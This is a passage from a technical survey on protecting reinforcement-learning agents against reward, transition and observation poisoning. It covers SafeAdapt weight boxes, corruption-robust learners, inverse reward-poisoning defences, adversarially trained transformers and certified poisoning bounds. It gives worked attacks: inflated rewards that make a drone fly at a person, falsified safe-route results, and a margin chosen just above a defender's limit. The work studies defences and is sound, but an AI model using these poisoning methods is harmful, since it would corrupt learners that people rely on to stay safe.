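Engineers can often write such a rule without knowing the exact dynamics, for instance that an agent next to a hole must not move towards it. A program then applies the rule to every state and lists the safe actions for each safety-critical state, meaning a state where at least one action is unsafe. Unlike an average over the states the agent visits, this list doesn't change when a new policy takes the agent to different states.

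Next, SafeAdapt computes a box around the trained policy. Its smooth measure of safety is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions, and in every safety-critical state this total must exceed

M / (1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. A total above 50% would not always be enough. If two safe actions have probabilities of 38% and 23% and an unsafe one has 39%, the safe total is 61%, but the agent still picks the unsafe action. With M = 2 the threshold is two-thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one-third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one-third. For the drone M is 1 and the threshold is 50%. With weights that can move by 0.2, stop's probability is at least 55% when a person is ahead, if the drone converts scores to probabilities with the usual exponential formula.

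The agent can then learn a new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each step, SafeAdapt clips every weight to its permitted range:

θ ← min(max(θ̂, θ₀ − α), θ₀ + α)

Here θ₀ is the weight's original value, θ̂ is its value after the gradient step, and α is how far the weight may move. Anisimov and colleagues prove that, during learning, an agent updated this way never picks an action labelled unsafe on the original task. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, every safety-critical state has a safe action, the original policy meets the threshold, and the agent always takes its most probable action.

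### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent gets a reward of 1 for crossing the ice to a goal, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it gets a reward of 1 for each safe apple and -1 for each poisoned one. The agent first learned one layout and then adapted to another, with the holes or apples in different places.

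Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation, a common method that penalizes changes to weights that were important for an earlier task. These are averages over ten runs:

| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
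| | Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| | Unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old layout and let it learn the new one as well as unconstrained training did. In Frozen Lake, the unconstrained agent chose an unsafe action in only 12% of the critical states, but its usual path went through those states, so it fell into a hole in nine out of ten runs.

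The Poisoned Apple results show why the list of states matters. Every adapted agent completed its episodes safely, so a test of normal episodes would have found no difference between them. But two of the methods produced agents that would make unsafe choices in some critical states away from their usual paths. An attacker who could lead an agent into one of those states would trigger the unsafe choice.

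However, the box preserves only the agent's avoidance of forbidden actions, not its skill at the task. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt therefore lost more than half of the old layout's reward, just as unconstrained training did.

The researchers also tested larger versions of Frozen Lake. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt still made a safe choice in every critical state on the old layout, while elastic weight consolidation did so in 79% of them and unconstrained training in 49%. This time, however, SafeAdapt earned less reward on the new layout than the other methods, 0.88 compared with 1.00. The experiments used the same penalty strength for elastic weight consolidation throughout, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved more safety.

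### Why a strong reward can outweigh a penalty

Elastic weight consolidation subtracts a penalty from the reward that the agent tries to maximise:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was for the old task, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh a KL penalty.

In the drone example, forward's weight on lateness starts at 1. If λF is 10 and raising the weight adds reward at a rate of g per unit, the agent gains most by raising it by g/10. An honest bonus for punctual deliveries might give a g of 1 and raise the weight to 1.1. An attacker who inflates the bonus until g is 12 raises the weight to 2.2. Forward then scores 2.2 and stop scores 2, so a late drone flies at the person. SafeAdapt would cap the weight at 1.2, however large the bonus.

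A larger λ would resist this particular attack, but it would also slow honest learning, and the attacker could respond with a larger bonus.

### What an attacker can still do

Neither paper tests its method against an attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the data for an update "may be adversarially chosen", and their definition of a safe update covers every possible dataset. Anisimov and colleagues consider only ordinary changes of task. The conclusions below are inferred from the papers' theorems, not from experiments.

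False rewards can't push the parameters out of the box. The clipping step depends only on the parameters, so it makes no difference how large the rewards are, how long the attack lasts or how much the attacker knows. If the target policy takes a forbidden action in a listed state, the agent can't learn that policy, whatever margin the attacker creates. False votes and falsified records of transitions can't get around the clipping either, as long as they affect only what the agent learns. This guarantee holds for any amount of poisoning, whereas certificates that limit the effect of poisoned data usually hold only up to a certain amount.

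The attacker can still steer the agent freely within the box. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that reaches the goal, so an agent in Frozen Lake could learn to wander safely without ever reaching it. The attacker can also teach the agent any harmful behaviour that the engineers failed to label as unsafe.

Altered dynamics are more dangerous because they can make the labels wrong. Suppose a drone normally stops within four metres, so its engineers allow it to fly forward if the nearest person is six metres away. If an attacker makes its landing surface slippery or creates a strong tailwind, the drone may need seven metres to stop. It could then hit someone even though its policy followed every label. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) describes the same problem for robots whose safe states engineers compute in advance. It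 proposes starting with a cautious set of safe states and updating the set as the robot learns how it moves. This could backfire under attack, because an attacker who controls the robot's surroundings also influences what the robot learns about them.

SafeAdapt labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm at the next step, so the labels stay correct when an attacker only makes possible outcomes more or less likely. For example, in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, the peer steered the victim by changing how often the peer took each of its own actions. If engineers had allowed for all of those actions when they wrote the labels, the guarantee would still hold. To defeat it, the attacker has to create an outcome that the engineers thought impossible.

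False observations can make the agent apply a safe rule in the wrong state. If someone blinds the drone's sensor so that p is 0 when a person is ahead, every policy in the box makes a late drone fly forward. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input includes a marker that identifies the layout, and the certificate covers only inputs marked as the old layout. An attacker who switched the marker while the agent was on the old layout could make it follow its path for the new layout and walk into a hole.

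This attack is evasion, and the box does not prevent it from deceiving the agent while the observations are false. Once they are correct again, the agent chooses safely in every listed state, even if it learned from the false observations. The box therefore prevents poisoning from doing lasting damage in those states.

Limiting the weights also does not protect against false entries in an agent's stored context. For that, the certificate would have to cover each possible memory as a separate state.

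The operator can move the box as the agent learns. Moving an ordinary distance limit this way would be risky, but each new box gets its own proof, so moving it doesn't weaken safety as long as the specification stays the same. The operator must still keep attackers away from the labels and any stored data that define what counts as safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a version that recomputes the box from saved examples of earlier tasks. If an attacker supplied some of those examples, the new box could be proved to satisfy the wrong specification.

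### Exploration and large state spaces

SafeAdapt's guarantee applies only if the agent always takes its most probable action. Parameters in the drone's box can give flying forward a 45% probability when a person is ahead. The drone is safe if it always picks the more likely action, but it would often fly forward if it sampled its actions from these probabilities. This is a serious limitation for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because PPO and similar methods learn by sampling actions. An operator would need to block forbidden actions during exploration with a separate runtime guard, or explore only in simulation.

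The requirement to list every safety-critical state is also restrictive. A program can do this for a grid of 64 cells, but not for every camera image or every combination of continuous position and speed. Dividing a continuous range into cells makes the list finite, but testing one point in each cell would prove nothing about the other points in that cell. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states, and how the size of the box depends on the network, to future work. They suggest that methods that calculate tighter bounds could give larger boxes but would take more computation, and that probabilistic guarantees may be more practical for complex systems.

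Proving parameters safe is harder for language models, because no one can list every conversation in which a reply might be harmful. Even without an attacker, training on harmless data often weakens a model's safety behaviour, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026). *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses this by estimating which directions of change in a model's added weights matter most for safety. It uses the same kind of importance measure as elastic weight consolidation and protects the directions that account for 90% of the total importance. That may reduce accidental damage, but an estimate from sample data doesn't prove that changes in the remaining directions are safe, and an attacker would look for ones that aren't.

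## Training learners to withstand manipulated experience

A safe parameter region limits what an attacker can teach an agent, but researchers have also tried to make agents harder to mislead. One aim is a policy that performs well while someone disturbs its surroundings, and another is a learning rule that still finds a good policy when part of its experience is false. A learner that is easy to steer can still produce a robust policy, so these aims are different, although people often treat them as the same.

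### Policies that withstand disturbance

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent judges each action by the worst case in that range:

V(s) = maxₐ min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every probability distribution over next states the designer considers possible for action a in state s. Rewards can have an uncertainty set too.

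Suppose a drone can take a short route that earns 10 on arrival and loses 50 in a crash, or a long route that always earns 6. If the chance of a crash is 1%, the short route earns 9.4 on average. If the designer allows for any chance up to 10%, the short route's average could be as low as 4, so the drone takes the long route, and an attacker would gain nothing by making the short one more dangerous.

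Adversarial training aims for a similar result by having the agent practice against an opponent. This second learner controls disturbances, such as pushes on a robot or noise in its sensors, and gets more reward when the agent does badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this opponent, just as it can train an attacker who changes rewards. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* shows that it can also train attackers who change states, observations or actions. The survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites findings that adversarial training of neural networks takes a lot of computing power, and that more sophisticated attacks can still defeat well-defended networks.

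Both methods produce a policy, and their guarantees or test results apply only to that policy. If the drone keeps learning with an ordinary update rule, false records can lead it to a different policy. Letting the drone estimate the uncertainty set from experience doesn't solve this. An attacker could keep the short route unusually calm until the drone concluded that the chance of a crash was at most 0.5%. The route's worst case would then rise to 9.7, and the drone would switch to it just before the attacker made it dangerous again.

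### Learners that allow for false data

A corruption-robust learner is designed for an attacker who can change its results by up to a total of C. After n tries of an action, the average result could be wrong by up to C/n, on top of ordinary random error. The learner widens each action's confidence interval by that amount and takes the action with the highest upper limit.

This would defeat the attack on the robot with two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 1.0 and the unsafe one 0.6, and the attacker makes the safe route appear to give 0.5. A total change of 5,000 was enough to steer an ordinary learner through a million trips. Suppose the robot allows for a C of 5,000, and ignore random error. The attacker can falsify 10,000 safe trips before reaching that total. The safe route's average is then 0.5, but its upper limit is 0.5 + 5,000/10,000 = 1.0, and it stays at 1.0 as genuine results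 come in. The unsafe route's upper limit after m trips is 0.6 + 5,000/m, which falls to 1.0 after 12,500 trips. The robot then abandons the unsafe route, having lost 5,000 in true reward, compared with at least 396,000 for the ordinary learner.

The drawback of this protection is that the intervals are just as wide when nobody is attacking, so the same robot would still take the unsafe route about 12,300 times in a million trips. Limiting regret therefore doesn't limit unsafe actions. If the unsafe route endangers people, this robot needs a separate safeguard while it learns.

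The robot also has to guess C. If it allows for only 1,000, it gives up on the safe route much sooner, and the attacker has to falsify only about 9,900 trips, by a total of 4,950. The attacker can then keep the robot on the unsafe route for the other 990,000 trips, as if the robot had no defence.

Some learners instead use robust estimates, such as a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards recorded for each action and averages the rest. This works when the attacker has altered a small share of each action's results. It fails when the attacker falsifies every result for the robot's safe route and no others, even though 99% of the whole log is genuine.

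### What the bounds promise

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees for agents that make sequences of decisions while an attacker corrupts both rewards and transitions. Its learner doesn't need to know the amount of corruption, C, but its worst-case regret grows as C√T + C², according to *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Over a million trips, a C of 400 would make the first term 400,000, which is the most the robot can lose. The 2021 paper gave a bound in which corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it.

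A recent bound of this additive kind comes from *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026):

regret ≲ U + √(UC) + H^(3/2) S^(7/2) A^(3/2) log²(T)

U = H² S⁴ A log²(T) / Δ_min

T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Δ_min is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, and ≲ omits a constant factor. The first and last terms are the reward lost while learning without corruption, and √(UC) is the extra loss due to C.

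The usefulness of such a bound depends on two definitions. The first is how C counts changes that the agent never experiences. In bandit problems, where an action does not affect later situations, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts the largest change to any action in each round, whether or not the agent takes that action. By this count, an attacker who would subtract 0.5 from the reward for any safe trip adds 500,000 to C over a million trips, even if the robot makes only 10,000 safe trips.

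*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) separates weak corruption, where the attacker must commit to the changes before the learner picks its action, from strong corruption, where the attacker can see the action first. Its C includes only changes to results the learner receives, which suits the attack on the robot much better. The learner has to know C in advance, and it can clip any reward outside the normal range to limit the damage from one enormous false reward.

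The second definition is of regret. Bounds with a √(UC) term usually compare the learner with the best policy on the altered rewards. Converting to true rewards can add as much as 2C to the regret, because the changes may have raised the rewards of the learner's policy and lowered those of the best one. The table applies the 2026 bound to the robot over a million trips, with H = S = 1, A = 2, Δ_min = 0.4 and a constant factor of 1. C counts the attacker's standing changes.

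| C | Regret on altered rewards, at most | Regret on true rewards, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 3,700 | 13,700 |
| 500,000 (0.5 per trip) | 23,300 | 1,023,300 |

When C is small, the bound is close to the regret of an unattacked learner. When C is proportional to time, the bound on true regret is well above 400,000, the most the robot could lose, so it gives no useful guarantee. The regret on altered rewards still looks low in that row because the robot is learning what the attacker wants.

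The bound also weakens as problems grow. With 10 steps, 20 states, 2 actions and a gap of 0.1, U is about 60 billion, far more than the 10 million decisions in a million episodes.

An attacker can make any learner lose true reward in proportion to the attacker's budget, C. The proof in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses a state with d actions, only one of which is best. The attacker hides the best action by tampering only when the learner tries it. A learner with no other clue tries it about once in d visits, so the attacker can hide it for dC/2 visits. With 10 actions and a C of 5,000, that is 25,000 visits, and the learner loses reward on most of them.

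When rewards are altered, the extra regret can be as low as √C in some problems, but not in all. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs problems in which actions near the best one are almost as good, which makes them hard to tell apart. With T at a million and C at about 94, √C is about 10. Ignoring constants, the unavoidable regret is about 21 in the mildest of these problems and 57 in a flatter one, where nearby actions are even closer in reward to the best. It approaches C as the problems get flatter still.

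Learners that don't know C can also withstand corruption better than ordinary ones. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tested one on a simulated problem with 20,000 decisions and limited resources. At the highest corruption level, 4,000, its regret was 1.3 percentage points higher than without corruption, compared with 2.6 points higher for a learner without the defence. But the robust learner performed visibly worse without corruption, so the paper doesn't claim that it was better overall.

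### Working backwards from the altered rewards

Corruption bounds must cover any pattern of changes within the budget, but a defender who knows how the attacker chooses the changes can do more. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean distance, that puts a target policy ahead of all others by a margin ε. It sets no limit on the size of that change.

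An attacker who economises leaves a trace. Once a rival policy trails the target by exactly ε, there is no reason to push it down further. The defender can find the target, because it is the best policy under the observed rewards, and then look for neighbouring policies that trail it by exactly ε. The true rewards must be

R = R̂ + Σ α (ψ_neighbour − ψ_target)

where R̂ is the observed reward, the sum runs over those neighbours, each α is some unknown number of at least zero, and ψ records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The defender then picks the policy whose worst score over all these possible rewards is highest. This takes no more than a linear program, and the chosen policy's true score is never below its score on the observed rewards.

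In the robot's case, the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1 lowers the safe route's reward to 0.75 and raises the unsafe route's to 0.85. Because the gap is exactly 0.1, the robot infers that the true rewards are 0.75 + α and 0.85 − α, for some unknown α of at least zero. It could lose a lot by favouring the unsafe route if α is large, and a little by favouring the safe route if α is zero. Taking each route half the time gives the best worst-case result, an average of 0.8 under both the true and the observed rewards. Without the defence, the attack would have reduced the robot's true reward from 1.0 to 0.6, so the defence recovers half the loss. Half the trips still use the unsafe route, because the defence protects the robot's reward and takes no account of a safety specification.

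In simulation, the defence raised the true score on Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain from −0.42 to 0.03, while the best policy scored 0.34. (The paper's caption gives −0.42 as the score on the poisoned rewards, but this must be a slip, since the defence would then have made matters worse.)

The defence's weakness is that the defender must know ε or choose an upper limit for it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the limit is too low, the defence adopts the target policy. If the robot looks only for margins up to 0.3, an attacker who uses a margin of 0.31 succeeds, and the total change rises only from 0.5 to 0.71. If the limit is too high, the robot may detect an attack where there is none. With honest rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 and a limit of 0.5, it would mistake the natural gap of 0.4 for an attacker's margin and again split its trips evenly, losing 0.2 per trip.

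Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also hides the exact margins. Letting the defence accept near matches helped in noisy tests but could weaken it when there was no noise. A deployed agent would face this problem constantly because it estimates its rewards from experience.

### Adjusting the defence as the attacker adapts

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which margin to assume. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and alters the rewards, and the defender picks a margin to assume and computes a policy as above. The attacker then sees that policy and the probabilities with which the defender chooses among margins. The attacker has no budget limit and also learns from round to round.

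The defender uses Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards choices that have scored well. Its regret, meaning how far its total score falls short of always using the best single assumed margin, is at most of order √(T D ln D), where T is the number of rounds and D is the number of margins to choose from. With 20 margins and 10,000 rounds, that is about 770, or 0.08 per round, ignoring constant factors.

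The defences were tested on the nine-state navigation task, where the target policy scores −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. Regret grew in proportion to time both for a defender that always assumed a margin of 0.5 and for an agent with no defence. Exp3's regret levelled off much sooner when it chose among 20 margins than when it ignored the altered rewards and chose directly among all 512 policies.

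A second algorithm does better when the true rewards vary randomly around a stable average. Its regret grows only as T^(1/3), or as log T if the attacker never changes the margin. However, it requires the complete true reward function and the attacker's strategy to be revealed after every round.

Even the first algorithm needs the true score of each policy it tries. An operator might be able to supply these scores from a source the attacker can't reach, such as independent audits, but an agent that gets all its rewards through the compromised channel can't obtain them. Nika and colleagues also prove that a defender must know the attack method. If the attacker can switch between two methods and the defender can't tell which is in use, the defender's regret can grow in proportion to time.

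### A model trained under attack

The last approach trains the learning process itself. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović start with a small transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it predicts the best next action from a record of its past actions and rewards.

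In the main test, the model has 500 tries to find the best of five actions, whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses an amount to add to each action's reward, but the change takes effect on only a random 40% of tries. The attacker's budget is 3, measured as the Euclidean length of the five changes.

For the defence, the researchers created 200 such tasks and gave each its own attacker. The attackers learned to reduce the model's true reward, while the model learned to name the truly best action from the poisoned record. After 20 rounds of this, they tested the model against attackers from separate training runs. The table shows average regret in true reward. (Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.)

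| Learner | Attacker trained against that type of learner | Random changes | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Model without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed-mean learner, tuned | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Thompson sampling is a standard method that chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the results so far. The adversarially trained model was by far the hardest to mislead deliberately, but it had the highest regret of the five learners under random changes of the same maximum size. A test that used only random changes would have ranked the learners in almost the opposite order from a test that used deliberate attacks.

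In practice, wide confidence intervals can greatly increase the regret of robust Thompson sampling. When the researchers set its corruption allowance as the theory recommends for unknown C, its regret without any attack was 49, compared with about 9 for the plain version. It beat the plain version only after they cut the allowance from 12.7 to 0.5 by trial and error.

Adversarial training also helped on a small grid with two goals, where higher scores are better. Under attack, the adversarially trained model scored 242, compared with 144 for the model without adversarial training. Without an attack, it scored 267, about 13% lower than the other model's 307. Natural policy gradient, a conventional learning algorithm, scored nearly as high under attack (229), but only after 100 episodes of practice on each task.

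### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to all these methods is that a defence built for one kind of attack may fail against an attacker who studies that defence. Zhang and colleagues showed how much faster an attack can work when the attacker watches the agent learn. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore also trained attackers that choose each false reward after reading the model's past actions and true rewards. The table compares two versions of the defended model, again by regret.

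| Model trained against | Attackers with fixed changes | Attackers who respond to the model | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with fixed changes | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Attackers who respond to the model | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |

The first version lost almost all its advantage against responsive attackers. Its regret was 88, compared with 98 for a model with no adversarial training, a difference within the margin of error. Training against responsive attackers restored much of the protection, but the model then did worse against fixed changes and apparently also when nobody attacked it. The results for responsive attacks vary widely between runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

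A larger attack budget hurt the model less than a new attack strategy did. When the researchers trained the model against attackers with a budget of 1 and tested it against attackers with a budget of 5, its regret rose only from 29 to 35. Choosing the right kinds of attack for training therefore matters more than choosing the right budget.

Even the responsive attackers are weaker than some described earlier. They can alter only a random 40% of steps, so they can't falsify every result of a particular action. They also try only to reduce reward, not to teach a chosen policy, so low regret in these tests doesn't rule out an attacker inducing one rare forbidden action. The training also requires someone to supply the true best action for each task. Replacing 30% of the supplied actions with the second-best action raised regret under attack from 24 to 41.

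## Proofs that bound what poisoned data can do

Sasnauskas and colleagues' defended model did well mainly against the kinds of attack it had trained on. A poisoning certificate proves that a stated property of the learned policy still holds if the attacker alters at most a given number of items in the learning data. The property might be that the agent takes the same action in a certain state or earns at least a certain reward. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of.

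Such a certificate no longer holds once the attacker exceeds the budget, unlike a safe parameter region, but it doesn't require the operator to confine the agent's parameters. The budget usually limits the number of altered items but not the size of each change, so the attacker may replace a record with anything.

### Splitting the data and voting

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first practical certificates of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of trajectories. Each trajectory records the states, actions and rewards of one run. COPA splits the trajectories into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies.

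A hash function, which is a fixed formula, assigns each trajectory to a group based only on the trajectory's contents. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one group, and so only one vote. If the assignment depended on a trajectory's position in the log, an attacker could delete one trajectory and shift all the later ones into different groups.

An altered policy can take a vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is more than 2K, an attacker who alters K groups can't change the choice. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for one action and 15 for another. If an attacker alters nine groups, the leading action still wins by at least 26 votes to 24. Altering a tenth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide.

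A certificate that tolerates nine altered groups covers only four replaced trajectories in the worst case, because the hash function may send the new trajectory to a different group from the original, so one replacement can affect two groups. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies is guaranteed to survive only 24 altered groups, no matter how large the log is. Using more groups raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data.

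An unchanged action is also a stricter requirement than most safety specifications impose. Suppose that when a person is ahead of a drone, 20 policies vote to stop, 18 to turn aside and 12 to fly forward. One altered group could produce a tie between stopping and turning, but both are safe. To find out whether flying forward could win, the operator can use a formula that Wu and colleagues derive for another purpose. Ignoring ties, action a can win after K alterations only if

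Σ max(nₐ′ − nₐ − K, 0) ≤ K

where nₐ is the number of votes for a, and the sum runs over the other actions a′. If the attacker makes all K altered policies vote for a, it has nₐ + K votes, and enough of those votes must come from actions that would otherwise still be ahead. For flying forward with K = 4, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6, so the forbidden action can't win. With K = 5 the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, and flying forward could at least tie.

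The defense is weakest when the vote is close, and an attacker may need to change the action in only a few critical states. Wu and colleagues therefore tried adding up the votes from several recent time steps. This helped in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, where the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. In the Atari game Breakout and the driving simulation Highway, voting on the current state alone was often better.

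### Why total reward is harder to certify

Certifying one action requires only the votes in one state. Certifying total reward also requires tracking where a changed action leads, because the policies may vote differently in the new state. COPA follows every path an attacker could cause and takes the lowest total reward. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each step, 20 steps give about a million paths. The search also requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

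Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that this limited COPA's search to 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout. They avoid the search by using differential privacy, a technique designed to protect personal records. Random noise during training ensures that a small change in the data can't greatly change the probability of learning any particular policy. If J is the expected reward without poisoning, the expected reward after poisoning is at least

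e^(−L) × (J − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible reward, δ is a small allowance for failure, and L is the privacy loss, which grows with the number of altered items. If L is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the agent keeps at least 61% of its reward. The bound applies to the policy's average reward, so the environment can be random and the actions continuous.

Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies for each game and also certified individual actions. For DQN agents, the table shows how many trajectories an attacker could alter without changing the agent's action, averaged over time steps.

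| Game | Defence | Reward without poisoning | Altered trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – |
| | COPA with 50 groups | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| | Noise level 2.0 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| | Noise level 3.0 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – |
| | COPA with 50 groups | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| | Noise level 2.0 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar reward, the noisy policies tolerated almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only about 15% more in Breakout. With either defence, the agent earned about a sixth less reward than an undefended agent.

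The paper's main claim is a much larger gain in Freeway, where the new method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The Freeway log had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one. The COPA figure therefore seems to come from a larger dataset, and the comparison is unreliable.

Both certificates compare policies learned from two versions of a fixed log, which is a poor fit for an agent that retrains on its own experience. If poisoned data change the agent's policy this month, the untampered trajectories it records next month will change too. The attacker may then have altered far more of the log than the records they tampered with directly. Changes to the surroundings are just as hard to count, since an attacker who makes a landing site slippery alters every trajectory recorded there.

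### An attacker who watches the learner

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify a learner that updates after every data point, against an attacker who sees everything it has learned so far. The learner's parameters θ change by a fixed rule:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ)

With probability p, the attacker chooses the data point zₜ from a permitted set. Otherwise the point is clean. The learner is a dynamical system, so its next state depends on its current state and an input. As in Zhang and colleagues' work on reward poisoning, the attacker faces a Markov decision process whose state includes the learner's current parameters θ. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of some loss ℓ(θ), such as the learner's error.

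Nobody can try every strategy for such an attacker, but Bose and colleagues prove a limit that covers them all. For any function λ of the parameters,

average loss ≤ max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

where θ′ is the next set of parameters, and E averages over the honest data and the chance that the point is false. The parameters stay within a bounded range, so λ can't keep rising, and its changes average out to zero over a long run. If the loss plus the expected change in λ is never more than 5, the average loss can't be more than 5 either.

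For example, suppose a system estimates the average fare from one district with a learning rate of 0.1. Honest fares average $45, 5% of the records are false, and a range check rejects any fare above $145. Let the loss be the amount θ by which the estimate is too high, and let λ be 10θ. The worst false fare is $100 too high, so the next error is on average at most 0.9θ + 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.9θ + 0.5. The expression in brackets is then at most θ + (9θ + 5) − 10θ = 5. The attacker therefore can't keep the estimate more than $5 too high on average, whatever false fares they submit and however long they continue.

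Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, for which convex optimisation can find the best certificate.

They then use the certificate to choose a better learning rule. They look for settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certified worst-case loss

where κ sets the importance of robustness. The honest data are unknown in advance, so they average this sum over similar tasks. For a linear classifier, the settings are the learning rate and the strength of a pull on the weights towards zero, which works like leakage in an adaptive controller. In one test, they chose the settings using pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then applied them to telling 1 from 7.

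The attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the data. The researchers tried three attacks on digits, clothing images and photographs, and the losses stayed below the certified limits. They also trained a linear model on features from a fixed language model to predict how helpful people would rate a chatbot's replies. Poorly chosen settings left this model open to attack, and the certified limits were correctly higher for those settings.

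In a further experiment, a learner estimated an average, with random noise added to each update as a defence. The researchers report that the noise greatly reduced the error under attack. This is harder to explain because the update is linear, so the noise adds its own error and doesn't weaken the attacker's influence. In the paper's formula for the certificate, more noise can only raise the limit. The results for classifiers are therefore better evidence that the method improves learning rules.

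The certificates cover the estimation of averages, linear classifiers and a linear reward model, none of which is close to deep reinforcement learning. The general limit applies to any update rule, but computing it for a neural network would require finding the worst case over every possible setting of the weights. The honest data in these problems also come from a fixed source, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's policy determines what it experiences next. Finally, the proof assumes that the attacker can't choose which steps to corrupt, so it doesn't cover one who falsifies every trip on a robot's safe route and no others. It also doesn't cover an attacker who needs only a single unsafe action, because the certificate limits the long-run average.

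### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for certifying ordinary neural-network training without splitting the data or changing the network. The method computes a box that contains every set of weights that training could produce under a poisoning attack. SafeAdapt, by contrast, uses its box to restrict the weights.

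Training starts from known weights, so the box begins as a single point. Before each update, the method calculates the range of possible values for every gradient, given any weights in the current box and the worst changes to up to n examples in the batch. It then expands the box to include all the weights the update could produce. Because it assumes the worst changes at every update, the proof also covers an attacker who watches the training and adapts.

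If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must clip each example's gradient, or a single example could move the weights without limit. Suppose each gradient is clipped to between −1 and 1, the learning rate is 0.02, and the attacker can replace 100 examples in every batch of 10,000. In one update, the false examples can shift a weight by at most

0.02 × 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.0004

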